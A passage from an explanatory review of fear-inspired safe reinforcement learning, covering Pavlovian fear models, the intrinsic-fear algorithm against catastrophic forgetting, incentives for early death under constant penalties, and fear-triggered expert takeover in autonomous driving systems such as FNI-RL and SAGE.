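Strong fixed fear also caused other kinds of rigidity. When Mahajan and colleagues moved the goal after 500 episodes, the flexible agent found it efficiently, but the agent with fear fixed at 0.5 was slow to adapt. In another grid, the agent started in a painful area and could choose to stay still. With constant fear, it often did, which counts as inhibition under the definitions used here. Staying still did not make the agent safer, because it remained in pain and failed to reach the goal within the 100-step limit.

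The result in a T-shaped maze looked more like caution. The left arm held a reward of 0.1, and the right arm held a reward of 1 behind a patch that caused at least 0.5 in pain. After discounting, the right arm was only slightly better, and an agent without fear chose the two about equally often. As the weight on fear rose, the agent chose the small, painless reward more often, avoiding a good deal of pain while giving up little return.

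The results may overstate the benefit of flexibility. Mahajan and colleagues tuned α_Ω and κ separately for each grid to find the best compromise between pain and steps, but the fixed weights in the main comparison were three round numbers. A constant weight of 0.4 might have done nearly as well as the flexible rule. They make what they call a modest claim, that some setting of the flexible rule improves the trade-off, though they also found that nearby settings gave similar results.

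The agent's fear settles at 0.42 instead of fading completely because the slips keep surprising it, even though it has little left to learn about the grid by the end of training. In the investment game of the previous section, aversion to losses was costly because the losses came from chance and there was nothing to learn from them. Ω has the same weakness because, as Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot separate chance from epistemic uncertainty. An agent that perfectly understood a noisy world would therefore always remain partly afraid.

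### Would a heavier penalty do as well?

The journal eLife published the reviewers' comments with the article. One reviewer objected that the simulations lacked a comparison with a simple Q-learner. Several simulations do include one, the agent with ω at zero, but none includes a Q-learner with larger punishments. The reviewer expected that such an agent would reproduce the results with a simpler model. Mahajan and colleagues conceded that it might, and wrote that they "do not argue for the necessity" of the Pavlovian system. They also granted that CVaR could produce similarly cautious choices.

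This could easily happen in the T-maze. Without discounting, the right arm is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the left arm is worth 0.1. If the designer doubles all punishments, the right arm is worth 1 − 1 = 0, and the simple learner goes left as well.

Mahajan and colleagues replied that if the reward on the right grows while the multiplier stays the same, the simple learner turns right again, but the fear memory remains. Mahajan and Seymour (2026) repeat in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* that later rewards, however large, cannot overwrite a separate fear memory. The memory does persist, but a large enough reward can still change the agent's behaviour. In the earlier example, advancing scored 0.06 at a weight of 0.9. If its value rises from 0.6 to 10 while V_p stays the same, advancing scores 1.0 and beats the 0.29 for withdrawing. Reward loses all its influence only at a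 weight of exactly 1, and an agent with that weight would never pursue a goal.

In comments on the first version of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making*, the same reviewer concluded that a large enough reward will still lead the agent to its death, so the model limits the accumulation of moderate pain but does not prevent sudden destruction. The reviewer suggested that the agent should discard any plan whose harm exceeds a fixed threshold. The authors replied that separate memory protects the agent "up to a point, of course", and that discarding plans would suit an agent that plans ahead, which theirs does not. The reviewer seems to be right, because a weighted average is the wrong kind of rule for a harm that no reward should outweigh.

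Penalties can also make optimal behaviour safe without a separate fear memory. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that some finite penalty for failure always makes the optimal policy safe, and that a larger one does no harm to optimality. Designers often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, but they can choose a large one. However, the theorem concerns optimal behaviour, which a learner reaches only at the end, if at all, and does not limit how many injuries the learner suffers before then. Any advantage of separate fear memory should therefore appear during learning. A test would compare total pain after an equal number of steps, trying several sizes of penalty for the simple learner. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not done this.

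To withdraw, the agent has to know which way is "away" from danger in every square. It learns this by pre-training in the same grid, with punishments only and from random starting points. Such training would do a real robot a great deal of harm, which the reported totals leave out because they cover only the 1,000 episodes of learning that follow. Mahajan and colleagues attribute animals' knowledge of how to withdraw to evolution. They also tried having the agent learn the withdrawal actions during the task itself, and report similar curves for pain and steps. That variant is more relevant to engineers because it needs no harmful pre-training.

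### Separate learners in robots

Later versions of MaxPain give a better idea of how separate learners perform outside small grids. In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) compared four learners on a simulated wheeled robot that used a camera and a laser scanner to cross three mazes. The reward for reaching the goal was 5, and the penalty for each collision was 0.5. They averaged the results over five runs.

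The standard single-reward learner, DQN, took the longest routes and had the most collisions. Another single-reward learner, SQL, collided much less but was conservative and took long routes. In the version Wang and Uchibe used, SQL values the next state by the average value of the available actions rather than the value of the best one. Its estimates therefore allow for some future mistakes, as a worst-case learner's do, without a separate memory. This suggests that part of MaxPain's safety comes from dropping the assumption of perfect future behaviour rather than from keeping reward and punishment apart.

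softDMP, a learner with fully separate reward and punishment values, found short routes, but its collisions varied widely in the most complex maze. Wang and Uchibe attribute this to the separation itself. softDMP combines the two values only when it chooses an action, so what the punishment half learns about danger never affects the reward half's estimates. Their new method, klDMP, pulls the two halves' policies towards each other throughout training. With klDMP, the robot learned a little more slowly at first, then navigated with steadier collision rates and competitive route lengths. The evidence is encouraging but not decisive, because Wang and Uchibe tuned klDMP for these experiments but took the settings for the competing methods from earlier work. They also did not test a single-reward learner with a heavier penalty for collisions.

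How well a separate fear memory works depends on the experience it receives. The grid experiments also showed the reverse of the loop that trapped the frightened agent. If the goal-seeking half became confident too early, the agent stopped collecting experience of danger, the punishment values failed to spread, and it took risky shortcuts. Blending each half's influence with a uniformly random policy helped. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) introduced separate experience storage for the two halves, which also helped because it gave each half enough to learn from.

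### People and jellyfish

Mahajan and colleagues also looked for the flexible weight in people. Twenty-eight healthy volunteers wore a virtual-reality headset and saw jellyfish of four colours, one at a time, over 240 trials. On each trial they either touched the jellyfish or withdrew their hand, and then received an electric shock or nothing. One colour was safer to touch and another safer to withdraw from. For these two, the safer action led to a shock 20 per cent of the time and the other action 80 per cent. For the other two colours, the chance of a shock was 50 per cent whatever the person did in the first half of the trials. In the second half, these colours followed the same rules as the first two.

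A person acting at random would have received about 120 shocks, and one who always knew the right action about 66. The volunteers averaged 89, so they learned a good deal. A Pavlovian bias would have made them withdraw too often from the jellyfish they needed to touch, and made them quicker to withdraw than to touch. Both effects should have shrunk as the outcomes became more predictable.

Mahajan and colleagues tested these predictions directly, and none of the predicted effects was significant. The withdrawal bias came closest, with p-values of 0.0504 for choices and 0.088 for reaction times. For the predicted declines, the p-values were 0.76 and 0.15. The one clear asymmetry was in the opposite direction, with people touching the jellyfish more often than they withdrew (p = 0.0004). Mahajan and colleagues argue that the simple measures were too noisy because they count random exploratory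 withdrawals as fearful and ignore any general preference for touching. Recordings of skin conductance and brain activity might have helped, but movement had corrupted them.

Support for the model comes from fitting four versions of it to each person's behaviour. The scores below estimate how well each version would predict unseen data, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
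|---|---|---|
| Instrumental learning | 8,201.5 | 12,539.1 |
| With a constant preference for one action | 7,960.0 | 12,303.0 |
| With a fixed Pavlovian weight as well | 7,947.8 | 12,296.4 |
| With a flexible Pavlovian weight instead | 7,863.8 | 12,205.5 |

The constant preference, which for most people favoured touching, improved the scores by far the most. A fixed fear weight added little. Making the weight flexible improved the scores by a further 84 and 91 points, so something in people's behaviour changed over the session in roughly the way the model describes.

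It is less clear whether that something was fear. Uncertainty only decreased in this experiment, so the fitted weight declined over time. Any other influence that wears off over 240 trials, such as getting used to the shocks, might also make a declining weight fit better than a constant one. Mahajan and colleagues note that a stricter test would include jellyfish that become less predictable halfway through. Fear should then rise again if it follows uncertainty.

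### Anxiety as pessimism, or as fear that does not fade

The same models offer two explanations of why some people avoid things that are no longer dangerous, or never were. Zorowitz and others, whose work Mahajan and Seymour review, start from pessimism about one's own future actions. In place of the best next action, their learner uses a mixture of the best and the worst:

V(s′) = (1 − β) × max Q(s′, a) + β × min Q(s′, a)

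At β = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. Suppose the final step on the path to the cliff edge has a value of −1, every exit has a value of 0, and there is no discounting. Five steps before the final one, walking on has a value of −β⁵, which is 0 for the ordinary learner, −0.03 for β = 0.5, and −0.59 for β = 0.9. A person who doubts that they will stop in time has reason to fear the whole path, even if they judge the cliff itself correctly. This could explain why fear spreads to situations far from any threat.

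Mahajan and colleagues propose instead that the disorder is a failure to lower ω when a place becomes predictable. In their model, a high ω is appropriate while the place is new and confusing. They also apply the idea to chronic pain, where someone who is afraid to move never discovers that moving would bring relief. The model implies that therapy should help patients tell controllable threats from uncontrollable ones, rather than simply try to reduce all fear.

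Clinical research gives this some support. Brown, Price and Dombrovski (2023), in *Anxiety as a disorder of uncertainty*, point out that laboratory studies have not consistently found stronger learning of threats in anxious people. Anxious people do respond more to signals of safety, and they keep responding to a cue after it has stopped predicting harm. Brown and colleagues conclude that the problem is in how anxious people learn about uncertainty. Milder persistence is also common in healthy people. *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli* reports that participants gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear, and were still doing so at the end of 324 trials without a shock. They avoided it less when the reward for approaching was high, much as the scoring rule for ρ would predict.

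Patients who avoid more at the outset also benefit less from exposure therapy, even after controlling for symptom severity, and their avoidance declines before their other symptoms do. In this therapy, patients enter the feared situation and stay there, which gives them the experience that avoidance had prevented. A designer could do something similar for an over-fearful agent by sending it back to the places it avoids, in a simulator where mistakes do no harm, and checking whether V_p and ω decrease.

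## Does penalising predicted catastrophe stop agents from repeating disasters?

Avoidance preserved the fear memory in the grid experiments, but it can erase what a neural network has learned about danger. An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster trains almost entirely on safe states, and this training also shifts the network's estimates for dangerous ones. Over time, those estimates can become too favourable again, and the agent repeats the disaster.

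In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first released in 2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this problem in the deep Q-network (DQN), a Q-learner that uses a neural network instead of a table. A DQN stores recent experiences in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it. Early in training, the buffer contains many disasters, and the network learns to avoid them. The agent then fills the buffer with safe experience until the last disaster drops out, and the data no longer keeps the value estimates for dangerous states low. Their example is a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember that this is undesirable. Keeping every experience in the buffer would only slow the forgetting, since disasters would become a vanishing share of the samples. On this account, a heavier penalty doesn't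 help either, because it leaves the buffer along with the disaster.

### Do agents really forget?

An independent test soon supported this diagnosis. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play the video game Pong. They made the bottom of the screen off limits and set a penalty for trying to enter it that was larger than any score the agent could earn. A separate program blocked each attempt, and the researchers counted them. After mastering the game, the agent still made about 12 attempts per 1,000 episodes.

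The agent chose its actions partly at random, so the attempts could have been due to chance. When Saunders and colleagues removed the randomness, attempts rose to 79 per 1,000. When they kept the randomness but stopped the learning, attempts fell to 3, and with neither there were none. While learning continued, the probability that the network assigned to a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Continued learning was therefore the main cause, which suggests that the easiest remedy is to freeze the weights of any agent that no longer needs to learn.

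Some tasks encourage forgetting more than others. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, trained agents without a replay buffer on two simple games. In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A good player sees only a nearly upright pole, so its network overwrites what it had learned about tilted ones, and ordinary agents never held on to a good policy. In Catcher, fruit falls from random positions, so even a good player sees most of the possible situations, and ordinary agents learned the game without trouble. This difference matters for safety because a competent agent in a dangerous job, like a good driver who rarely skids, usually sees few dangerous situations and so risks forgetting what it learned about them.

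### The intrinsic-fear algorithm

For Lipton and colleagues' remedy, the designer only needs to be able to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. Alongside its usual Q-network and replay buffer, the agent has a second network, the *fear model* F, which maps a state to a number between 0 and 1. The fear model is trained on data from two additional buffers.

Whenever an episode ends in catastrophe, the agent puts the last k_r states before it into a *danger buffer*, where k_r is called the *fear radius*. The earlier states go into a *safe buffer*. If the fear radius is 5 and the agent dies on its 100th step, the last five states count as dangerous and the first 95 as safe. After every step, the fear model trains on a small batch, half from the danger buffer with the label 1 and half from the safe buffer with the label 0. Catastrophes are rare enough for the agent to store all of them,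 so the fear model keeps training on old ones long after the replay buffer has dropped them.

The fear model's output then lowers the target towards which the Q-network learns:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

The *fear factor* λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the step ends in catastrophe, there is no next state to value, so the target is r − λ. Suppose a step towards a cliff gives a reward of 0.9, the best next action has an estimated value of 20, and γ is 0.95. Without the penalty, the target is 19.9. With F at 0.5 and λ at 40, the penalty lowers it to −0.1. Lipton and colleagues raise λ gradually from zero over the early part of training, because they found that this makes training with large fear factors more stable.

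The fear signal changes what the Q-network learns but doesn't block any actions, and the Q-network can still forget. An agent that has forgotten the cliff will start to walk towards it, but it meets a penalty several steps before the edge and can relearn from that instead of from a fall. The method therefore makes forgetting less harmful, but only if the agent relearns quickly enough to avoid falling.

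Lipton and colleagues describe F as the probability of imminent catastrophe, but a model trained on batches split equally between dangerous and safe states will overstate that probability when danger is rare. Suppose 2 per cent of recorded states are dangerous, and some state is followed by catastrophe in exactly 2 per cent of cases. That state is no more dangerous than average, yet an ideal fear model trained this way would score it 0.5. F is better understood as a relative warning than as a probability, which makes it harder to choose λ or to explain to an overseer what a given level of fear means.

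### How much reward can fear cost?

Penalising some states might lead the agent to a worse policy, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends a fraction ε of its time in danger states, then the policy that is best under a fear penalty of size λ has an average reward per step within λ × ε of the best possible.

Since F is at most 1, the fear penalty lowers the original best policy's average score by at most λε. The best policy under fear scores at least as well as the original once the penalty is applied, and removing the penalty cannot lower its score. Its true average reward is therefore at least the original best policy's minus λε.

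With a fear factor λ of 0.5 and ε at 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01, one hundredth of the range of rewards. Raising λ to 40 raises the limit to 0.8, which guarantees almost nothing. If the best policy averages a reward of 0.9 per step, the policy trained with the fear penalty could average 0.1 without contradicting the theorem. If ε is 0.025 and λ is still 40, there is no guarantee, because the limit equals the full range of rewards.

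The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that the best policy rarely goes near danger, which is doubtful in some important cases. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave, up to the point where it cuts the customer. The best barber works very close to the skin, so ε is large. The theorem also assumes an accurate fear model, with no fear outside the danger zone. If F averages 0.1 along the best path, the loss can reach λ × 0.1. With λ = 40, that is four times the full range of rewards.

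A second theorem shows that the loss from an imperfect fear model shrinks as its training data grow. However, the proof multiplies the model's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity, by 3,200. For a model with a VC dimension of 100, the bound on its error rate would fall below 100 per cent only after more than 320,000 samples, so the theorem is of little use for setting a safety margin.

The two theorems show that fear need not greatly reduce an agent's reward, but neither guarantees a limit on the number of catastrophes. The evidence that fear prevents disasters comes from experiments.

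### Five games

Lipton and colleagues designed the first game, Adventure Seeker, to expose forgetting. The agent stands on a slope between positions 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right at each step, with some random noise. Its reward is its position, so it gets more reward higher up, but it dies if it goes over either edge. A sensible agent climbs, then turns back whenever it gets too close to the top. The ordinary DQN learned a good policy at first, then collapsed into always moving right. With a fear radius of 5 and a λ of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes and went on collecting reward indefinitely. This behaviour is clearly cautious, but the theorem does not explain it, since the best policy in this game probably spends much of its time near the edge.

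In Cart-Pole, the results depended heavily on the fear radius. With a short radius, some runs survived for millions of steps while others had many catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues found that, in the bad runs, F rose above zero for exactly the five moves before each failure, when the pole had already tilted too far to recover. In the better runs, F often lay between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a graded warning. When they widened the radius to 20, agents with fear far outperformed ordinary ones. A designer therefore has to know roughly how long recovery takes, which requires more prior knowledge than recognising a disaster afterwards. The variation between runs also made the agents less predictable, because an observer who knew the program and the task could not have told which agents would be safe.

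The other three games were Atari games, with a radius of 5 and a λ of 0.5, and each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, where the agent pilots a ship among rocks, the agent with fear earned more reward and died less often, so fear again made it more cautious. In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. An ordinary DQN exploring at random scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with fear improved rapidly. If fear had only inhibited the agent, the chicken would have stayed on the kerb. The fear penalty seems to have worked mainly as early feedback, because the agent could learn from each approaching car long before it scored a point.

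The result was different in Seaquest, a game in which a diver shoots fish and must surface for air. The agent with fear scored more but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way to trade lives for points. Fear improved the agent's play without making it more cautious or more inhibited.

The fear model had one advantage in the Atari comparisons because it received a label for every lost life, which the game score does not contain. An ordinary DQN with a fixed penalty for each lost life would have been a fairer comparison. On the toy problems, Lipton and colleagues did try using the same information more simply, by training the ordinary network more often on catastrophic states, and found no improvement. They concluded that the agent needs the wider danger zone as well as the memory of the disaster itself.

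### Forgetting since 2018

In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) still found forgetting in every kind of deep learning they tried, including a DQN on Cart-Pole. They measured it by training a network on its own predictions, which contain no new information, and counting any resulting change as forgetting. They also found that a moderate amount of forgetting made learning more efficient. If so, designers should not try to eliminate it, and a danger buffer that protects only the memories of disaster may be worth using.

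The problem also appears in much larger systems. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a language model that learned to fix software by reinforcement learning. Over 150 training steps, it lost about ten points of reward on tasks it no longer practised, and the share it solved in all four attempts fell from about 87 to 70 per cent. Part of the loss came from malformed or truncated answers rather than lost knowledge. The training score covered only current tasks, so it did not reflect the decline. Although this study involved coding rather than catastrophes, an overseer watching the training score of a safety-critical agent could similarly miss the loss of its caution. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) addresses the closely related problem of language models losing their safety training during later fine-tuning.

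Several remedies involve no fear signal. Kaplanis and colleagues attached to each of the network's weights a chain of hidden variables that change more and more slowly along the chain. The slow variables pull the weight back towards the values it has held over the long term. Agents with these variables learned Cart-Pole perfectly in most runs, without a replay buffer. In early attempts with larger Atari networks, the modified agents struggled to match ordinary ones.

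Another approach is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) combined this with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, a method they called Safe EWC. They compared it with CPO, which limits expected cost (a measure of unsafe behaviour). In one test, a robot arm learned a series of household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. CPO's violations jumped each time the task changed from turning a tap to pressing a button, even the second time, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. Safe EWC's violations did not jump, and its total cost was 64 per cent lower than CPO's. But its success rate was 84 per cent lower (14 per cent against 85 per cent), so this was largely inhibition. On a simpler task, a running robot with a speed limit and occasional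 missing legs, Safe EWC had a slightly higher reward than CPO (1,631 against 1,536) and a lower cost (393 against 496). That looks like caution, though costs varied widely across the five runs.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) goes further by computing a range of weight settings within which the agent provably keeps its old safe behaviour, then restricting later learning to that range. In two small grid worlds, it was the only method tested that kept perfect safety on the first task. The guarantee requires checking every safety-critical state, so the method can't yet be used on a camera-driven robot.

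*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) describes the recent method most similar to the danger buffer. Mice crossed an arena where a robot "predator" chased them and caught them with puffs of air. A simulated agent in the same arena succeeded about as often as the mice (80 per cent against 86), but it took direct routes close to the predator. Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the agent's remembered bad experiences by 200. They also penalised states in which its estimates varied greatly between actions, which happened when the predator was near. The average episode then grew from 7.1 steps to 13.9, close to the mice's 14.0, and the agent hesitated at the entrance in about a third of its runs, which it had never done before.

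This shows that the agent moved more like a mouse, but not that the predator caught it less often. If it was caught just as often, taking twice as long would be inhibition. Han and colleagues also report that a higher penalty weight can make the agent overly cautious and a lower one reckless. The fear radius caused the same sensitivity in Cart-Pole.

### Fear learned from someone else's examples

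A danger buffer starts empty, so an agent with intrinsic fear must experience some catastrophes before it can fear them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez and colleagues tried to avoid this by supplying the fear in advance. Their agent had to find a goal in Sidewalk, a simulated street scene. Episodes lasted at most 150 steps and ended without a penalty if the agent entered the danger.

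Before training, Sanchez and colleagues recorded 38 short sequences of an agent taking three steps towards the danger and 38 sequences of other movements. A memory network learned to tell the two apart. During training, the network compared the agent's last three views with these examples and imposed a penalty when the resemblance passed a threshold. A low threshold makes the agent easy to frighten. They compared three thresholds with an agent that had no fear and with an earlier design, which they call stimulus-based fear, that judged single images. All the agents learned with PPO, a standard method. The averages below cover five runs of 1,000 episodes, and the last column is the total fear penalty divided by the episode length.

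| Agent | Mean episode length | Mean task reward | Fear penalty per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Stimulus-based fear | 61 | 0.000 | 0.49 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 129 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | 0.000 | 0.03 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

Agents with a low or middle threshold lived somewhat longer than agents without fear. Episodes were longest on average with the middle threshold, although the discussion of the results at one point attributes the longest episodes to the low one. Agents with a high threshold died slightly sooner than those without fear, but the difference was smaller than the spread between runs.

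None of the agents could do the task. The best average reward in any condition was 0.001, while earlier methods that started from a good policy reached 0.77. The reported "comparable task success" means that all conditions failed about equally, so the agents' longer lives can't count as caution. Sanchez and colleagues write that a low threshold "traumatizes" the agent, which then stays away from anything resembling danger, and they compare this to generalised anxiety disorder. In the terms used here, it is inhibition. The experiment would have to be repeated with a learner that can reach the goal to show whether fear also produces caution.

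Stimulus-based fear did something worse than either. It nearly halved the agent's life.

### When an early death is the best policy

Sanchez and colleagues attribute this result to the image-based signal never quite reaching zero. The agent received a penalty at every step, wherever it went, and could end the penalties by dying.

A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an agent can walk to a goal in 60 steps for a reward of 0.6, enter the street after 5 steps, or wander until time runs out at 150 steps. The totals below assume no discounting and a constant fear of 0.5 per step, which is close to the average in the experiment. The last two columns also include possible remedies.

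| Choice | No fear | Fear of 0.5 per step | Fear, and a penalty of 30 for death | Fear, and a bonus of 0.6 per step alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 0.6 | −29.4 | −29.4 | 6.6 |
| Step into the street | 0 | −2.5 | −32.5 | 0.5 |
| Wander | 0 | −75 | −75 | 15 |

The agent with the constant fear penalty does best by dying at once, even if it knows the way to the goal. Going to the goal is better only if the penalty is below about 0.011 per step. A learner that never finds the goal, as in Sidewalk, gains even less by staying alive.

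Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. Death has a value of zero because it ends further experience. The agent therefore avoids any action that means certain immediate death if all rewards are positive, and takes such an action whenever it can if all rewards are negative. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but here it can reverse them because the value of death stays at zero. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, reduces the problem to three states, one of which ends the episode. When every reward is −1, the best policy is to go to that state immediately.

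*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) finds the same trap in a pendulum task and describes the two usual remedies, a penalty for ending the episode and a bonus for each step survived. Both must be set carefully. In the example, the death penalty must exceed 26.9, and a more distant goal would require a larger one. A bonus of exactly 0.5 would cancel the fear, but at 0.6 the agent does best by wandering until time runs out, so the remedy for suicide produces inhibition.

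Lipton and colleagues' algorithm subtracts λ from the reward for a fatal step, and *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* similarly gives fatal transitions a large negative target. This protects the agent only if fear stays near zero in safe places. If F is 0.1 everywhere, the fear penalties over ten steps add up to the penalty for one death, whatever the value of λ. With λ at 0.5, the fear penalty is 0.05 a step, which ordinary rewards can easily outweigh. With λ at 40, it is 4 a step, so even an agent earning the maximum reward of 1 loses 3 a step, and after 14 steps it would have done better to die at the start. A designer can check for this fault before training the agent by running the fear model on states known to be safe and comparing the average penalty with the reward available there.

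## Does a fear signal help cars and robots decide when to slow down or hand over control?

The fear model of Lipton and colleagues changes what an agent learns, but it doesn't act when a van pulls out in front of a car. Some designers of driving systems want a signal that also works at that moment, by making the car brake or handing control to a better driver. Three such systems base fear on much the same things, the expected harm and the uncertainty of the prediction, but use it differently.

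The earliest of these methods is FNI-RL (fear-neuro-inspired reinforcement learning). He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, modelled it on the amygdala, a brain structure that can trigger defensive responses to threats. According to *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), FNI-RL trains two agents. The driving agent solves a constrained decision problem, seeking reward while keeping its accumulated fear under a limit. The other agent is an adversary that learns to disturb the driver in the ways that most increase its fear signal, so the driver practises in high-fear situations.

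He and colleagues report that FNI-RL had fewer safety violations than other learning systems and performed comparably to 30 certified human drivers. Their university, NTU (2024), adds that it did better than the human drivers at avoiding a vehicle that suddenly cut into its lane. These tests were simulations, according to Sumability's *New AI System for Self-Driving Cars Learns from Human Fear*. The human drivers may have driven less carefully than they would on a road because they couldn't be hurt.

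### When the expert takes over

SAGE, from *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, uses a fear signal to decide who drives. It pairs fear with curiosity, as did an earlier navigation system from Hu, Mo and colleagues' *"Feariosity"-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*.

SAGE learns a *world model*, a set of neural networks that predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation from the current state and the intended action. Fear is a weighted sum:

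F = β × ĉ + (1 − β) × σ̂

Here ĉ is the predicted probability of a violation, σ̂ is the model's uncertainty on a comparable scale, and β sets the balance between them. SAGE can also run the model several steps ahead to catch dangers that take time to develop.

An expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold τ, which depends on how badly the model has been predicting:

C = the distance between the predicted and the actual next state

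τ = τ_max − ρ(C) × (τ_max − τ_min)

The function ρ uses a running average of recent values to convert C into a number between 0 and 1. Although C is called curiosity, it makes the agent quicker to hand over control.

Suppose β is 0.7, the predicted cost is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.6. Fear, F, is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39. Let the threshold, τ, range from 0.2 to 0.5. If normalised surprise is 0.2, τ is 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.44, which is above F, so the car drives on. If surprise is 0.6, τ falls to 0.32, and the expert takes over. Fear is the same in both cases, and the road may be too, but the car's recent history is different. A pedestrian could not foresee the handover, though an overseer with a display of F and τ could. The expert also keeps control for a short time after each takeover, so that a brief spike in fear doesn't make control switch back and forth.

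SAGE's uncertainty measure, σ̂, is questionable because it leaves out disagreement between networks, the usual sign of epistemic uncertainty. Each network predicts an average and a spread, and σ̂ is the mean of the spreads. If five networks all predict that a cyclist will be 10 metres away, give or take 2, σ̂ is 2 before scaling. If their predictions range from 5 to 15 metres, each give or take 0.5, σ̂ is only 0.5, even though the disagreement shows that the networks cannot reliably predict where the cyclist will be. Fear may therefore respond more to randomness than to epistemic uncertainty, as the surprise signal in the Pavlovian model did. The moving threshold compensates to some extent, but only after a prediction has failed.

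### What SAGE learns from a takeover

SAGE also uses the expert's actions as training data. It pulls the policy towards the expert's action with a weight of exp(Q_expert − Q_agent), where the Q values are its own estimates of how good each action is. The weight is 1 if the two estimates are equal, 2.7 if the expert's is one unit higher, and 0.37 if it is one unit lower.

Fear enters the learning as well, as a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. A violation ends the run and counts as −c*. SAGE's designers assume that once the car is on course for a violation, it will happen within H steps, and they choose c* so that every unsafe run should be worth less than every safe one:

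c* = (r_max − r_min) / (γ^H × (1 − γ)) + λ / γ^H − r_max / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ at 0.99, H at 10 and λ at 1, c* is about 11.7. Without fear it would be 10.6, so the ordinary crash penalty accounts for nearly all of c* in this argument.

The derivation also seems to have a gap, because it subtracts fear once per run, whereas the learning rule subtracts it at every step. If fear stayed at 0.5 throughout a long safe run, the penalties would add up to about 50, and an agent that earned less than about 0.38 reward a step would do better to crash at once. This is the early-death problem described in the previous section, and a rising λ would make it worse. In the experiments, fear fell as SAGE learned, so the problem may not have arisen, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

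### How much of SAGE's success comes from fear?

One experiment tested whether a fear signal responds to a change of surroundings. A simulated car drove one route for 1,000 episodes and then a different one for 500, with buses, fire engines and ambulances added to the traffic. FNI-RL and SAC, a standard reinforcement learner, both had more collisions after the switch. SAGE's performance fell less and recovered faster. Its fear signal and number of takeovers jumped at the switch and later declined, as a useful warning signal should. But the expert on the new route was a policy that had already mastered it, so SAGE received guidance that FNI-RL and SAC did not.

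A larger comparison used traffic recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. The researchers trained each system on 400 short scenarios and tested it on another 100. They also made adversarial versions, in which other vehicles behaved more dangerously, for instance by cutting in. The figures below are averages over five runs on the test scenarios.

| Method | Success, normal | Collisions, normal | Success, adversarial | Collisions, adversarial | Speed, adversarial (m/s) |
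|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71.0% | 21.2% | 46.8% | 43.8% | 8.38 |
| TD3 (another standard learner) | 73.4% | 20.6% | 44.0% | 46.6% | 8.52 |
| FNI-RL | 83.8% | 12.4% | 63.8% | 29.0% | 8.07 |
| SAGE | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6% | 13.2% | 7.94 |

Both systems with fear collided less and succeeded more often than SAC, and they drove only 4 to 5 per cent slower in the adversarial scenarios, so they were being cautious rather than simply holding back.

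The comparison doesn't settle whether fear made the agents cautious. A collision took one point off the reward, while each unit of forward progress added one. If the unit is a metre, as the speeds suggest, SAC's explicit penalty for hitting another vehicle only cancelled the reward for driving one metre. A crash that ends the drive also forfeits the reward for later progress, so the real deterrent was larger. Still, a learner with a heavier crash penalty would have been a fairer baseline, as would SAC-Lag, which *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes as SAC with an added safety constraint, but the comparison includes neither.

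The comparison also omits the expert, which in the Waymo tests was a separate policy trained with standard reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. If this policy drove much better than SAC, SAGE may have gained mostly by copying it. If it drove no better, copying can't explain much of the gain, which more likely came from fear, the world model or the timing of takeovers. SAGE was not tested with fear, the expert, the imitation or the world model removed, so these results cannot separate their contributions. A direct test of the trigger would keep the expert and the number of takeovers fixed, and compare takeovers prompted by fear with takeovers prompted by uncertainty alone or made at random.

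SAGE was the only one of the three systems that ran on a physical machine, a small ground robot with a laser scanner. The robot drove each of four indoor courses 20 times. The table shows successful runs for SAGE and four of the seven other methods.

| Method | Narrow gap | Detour round a barrier | Obstacle crossing the path | Obstacle approaching and cutting in | Total out of 80 |
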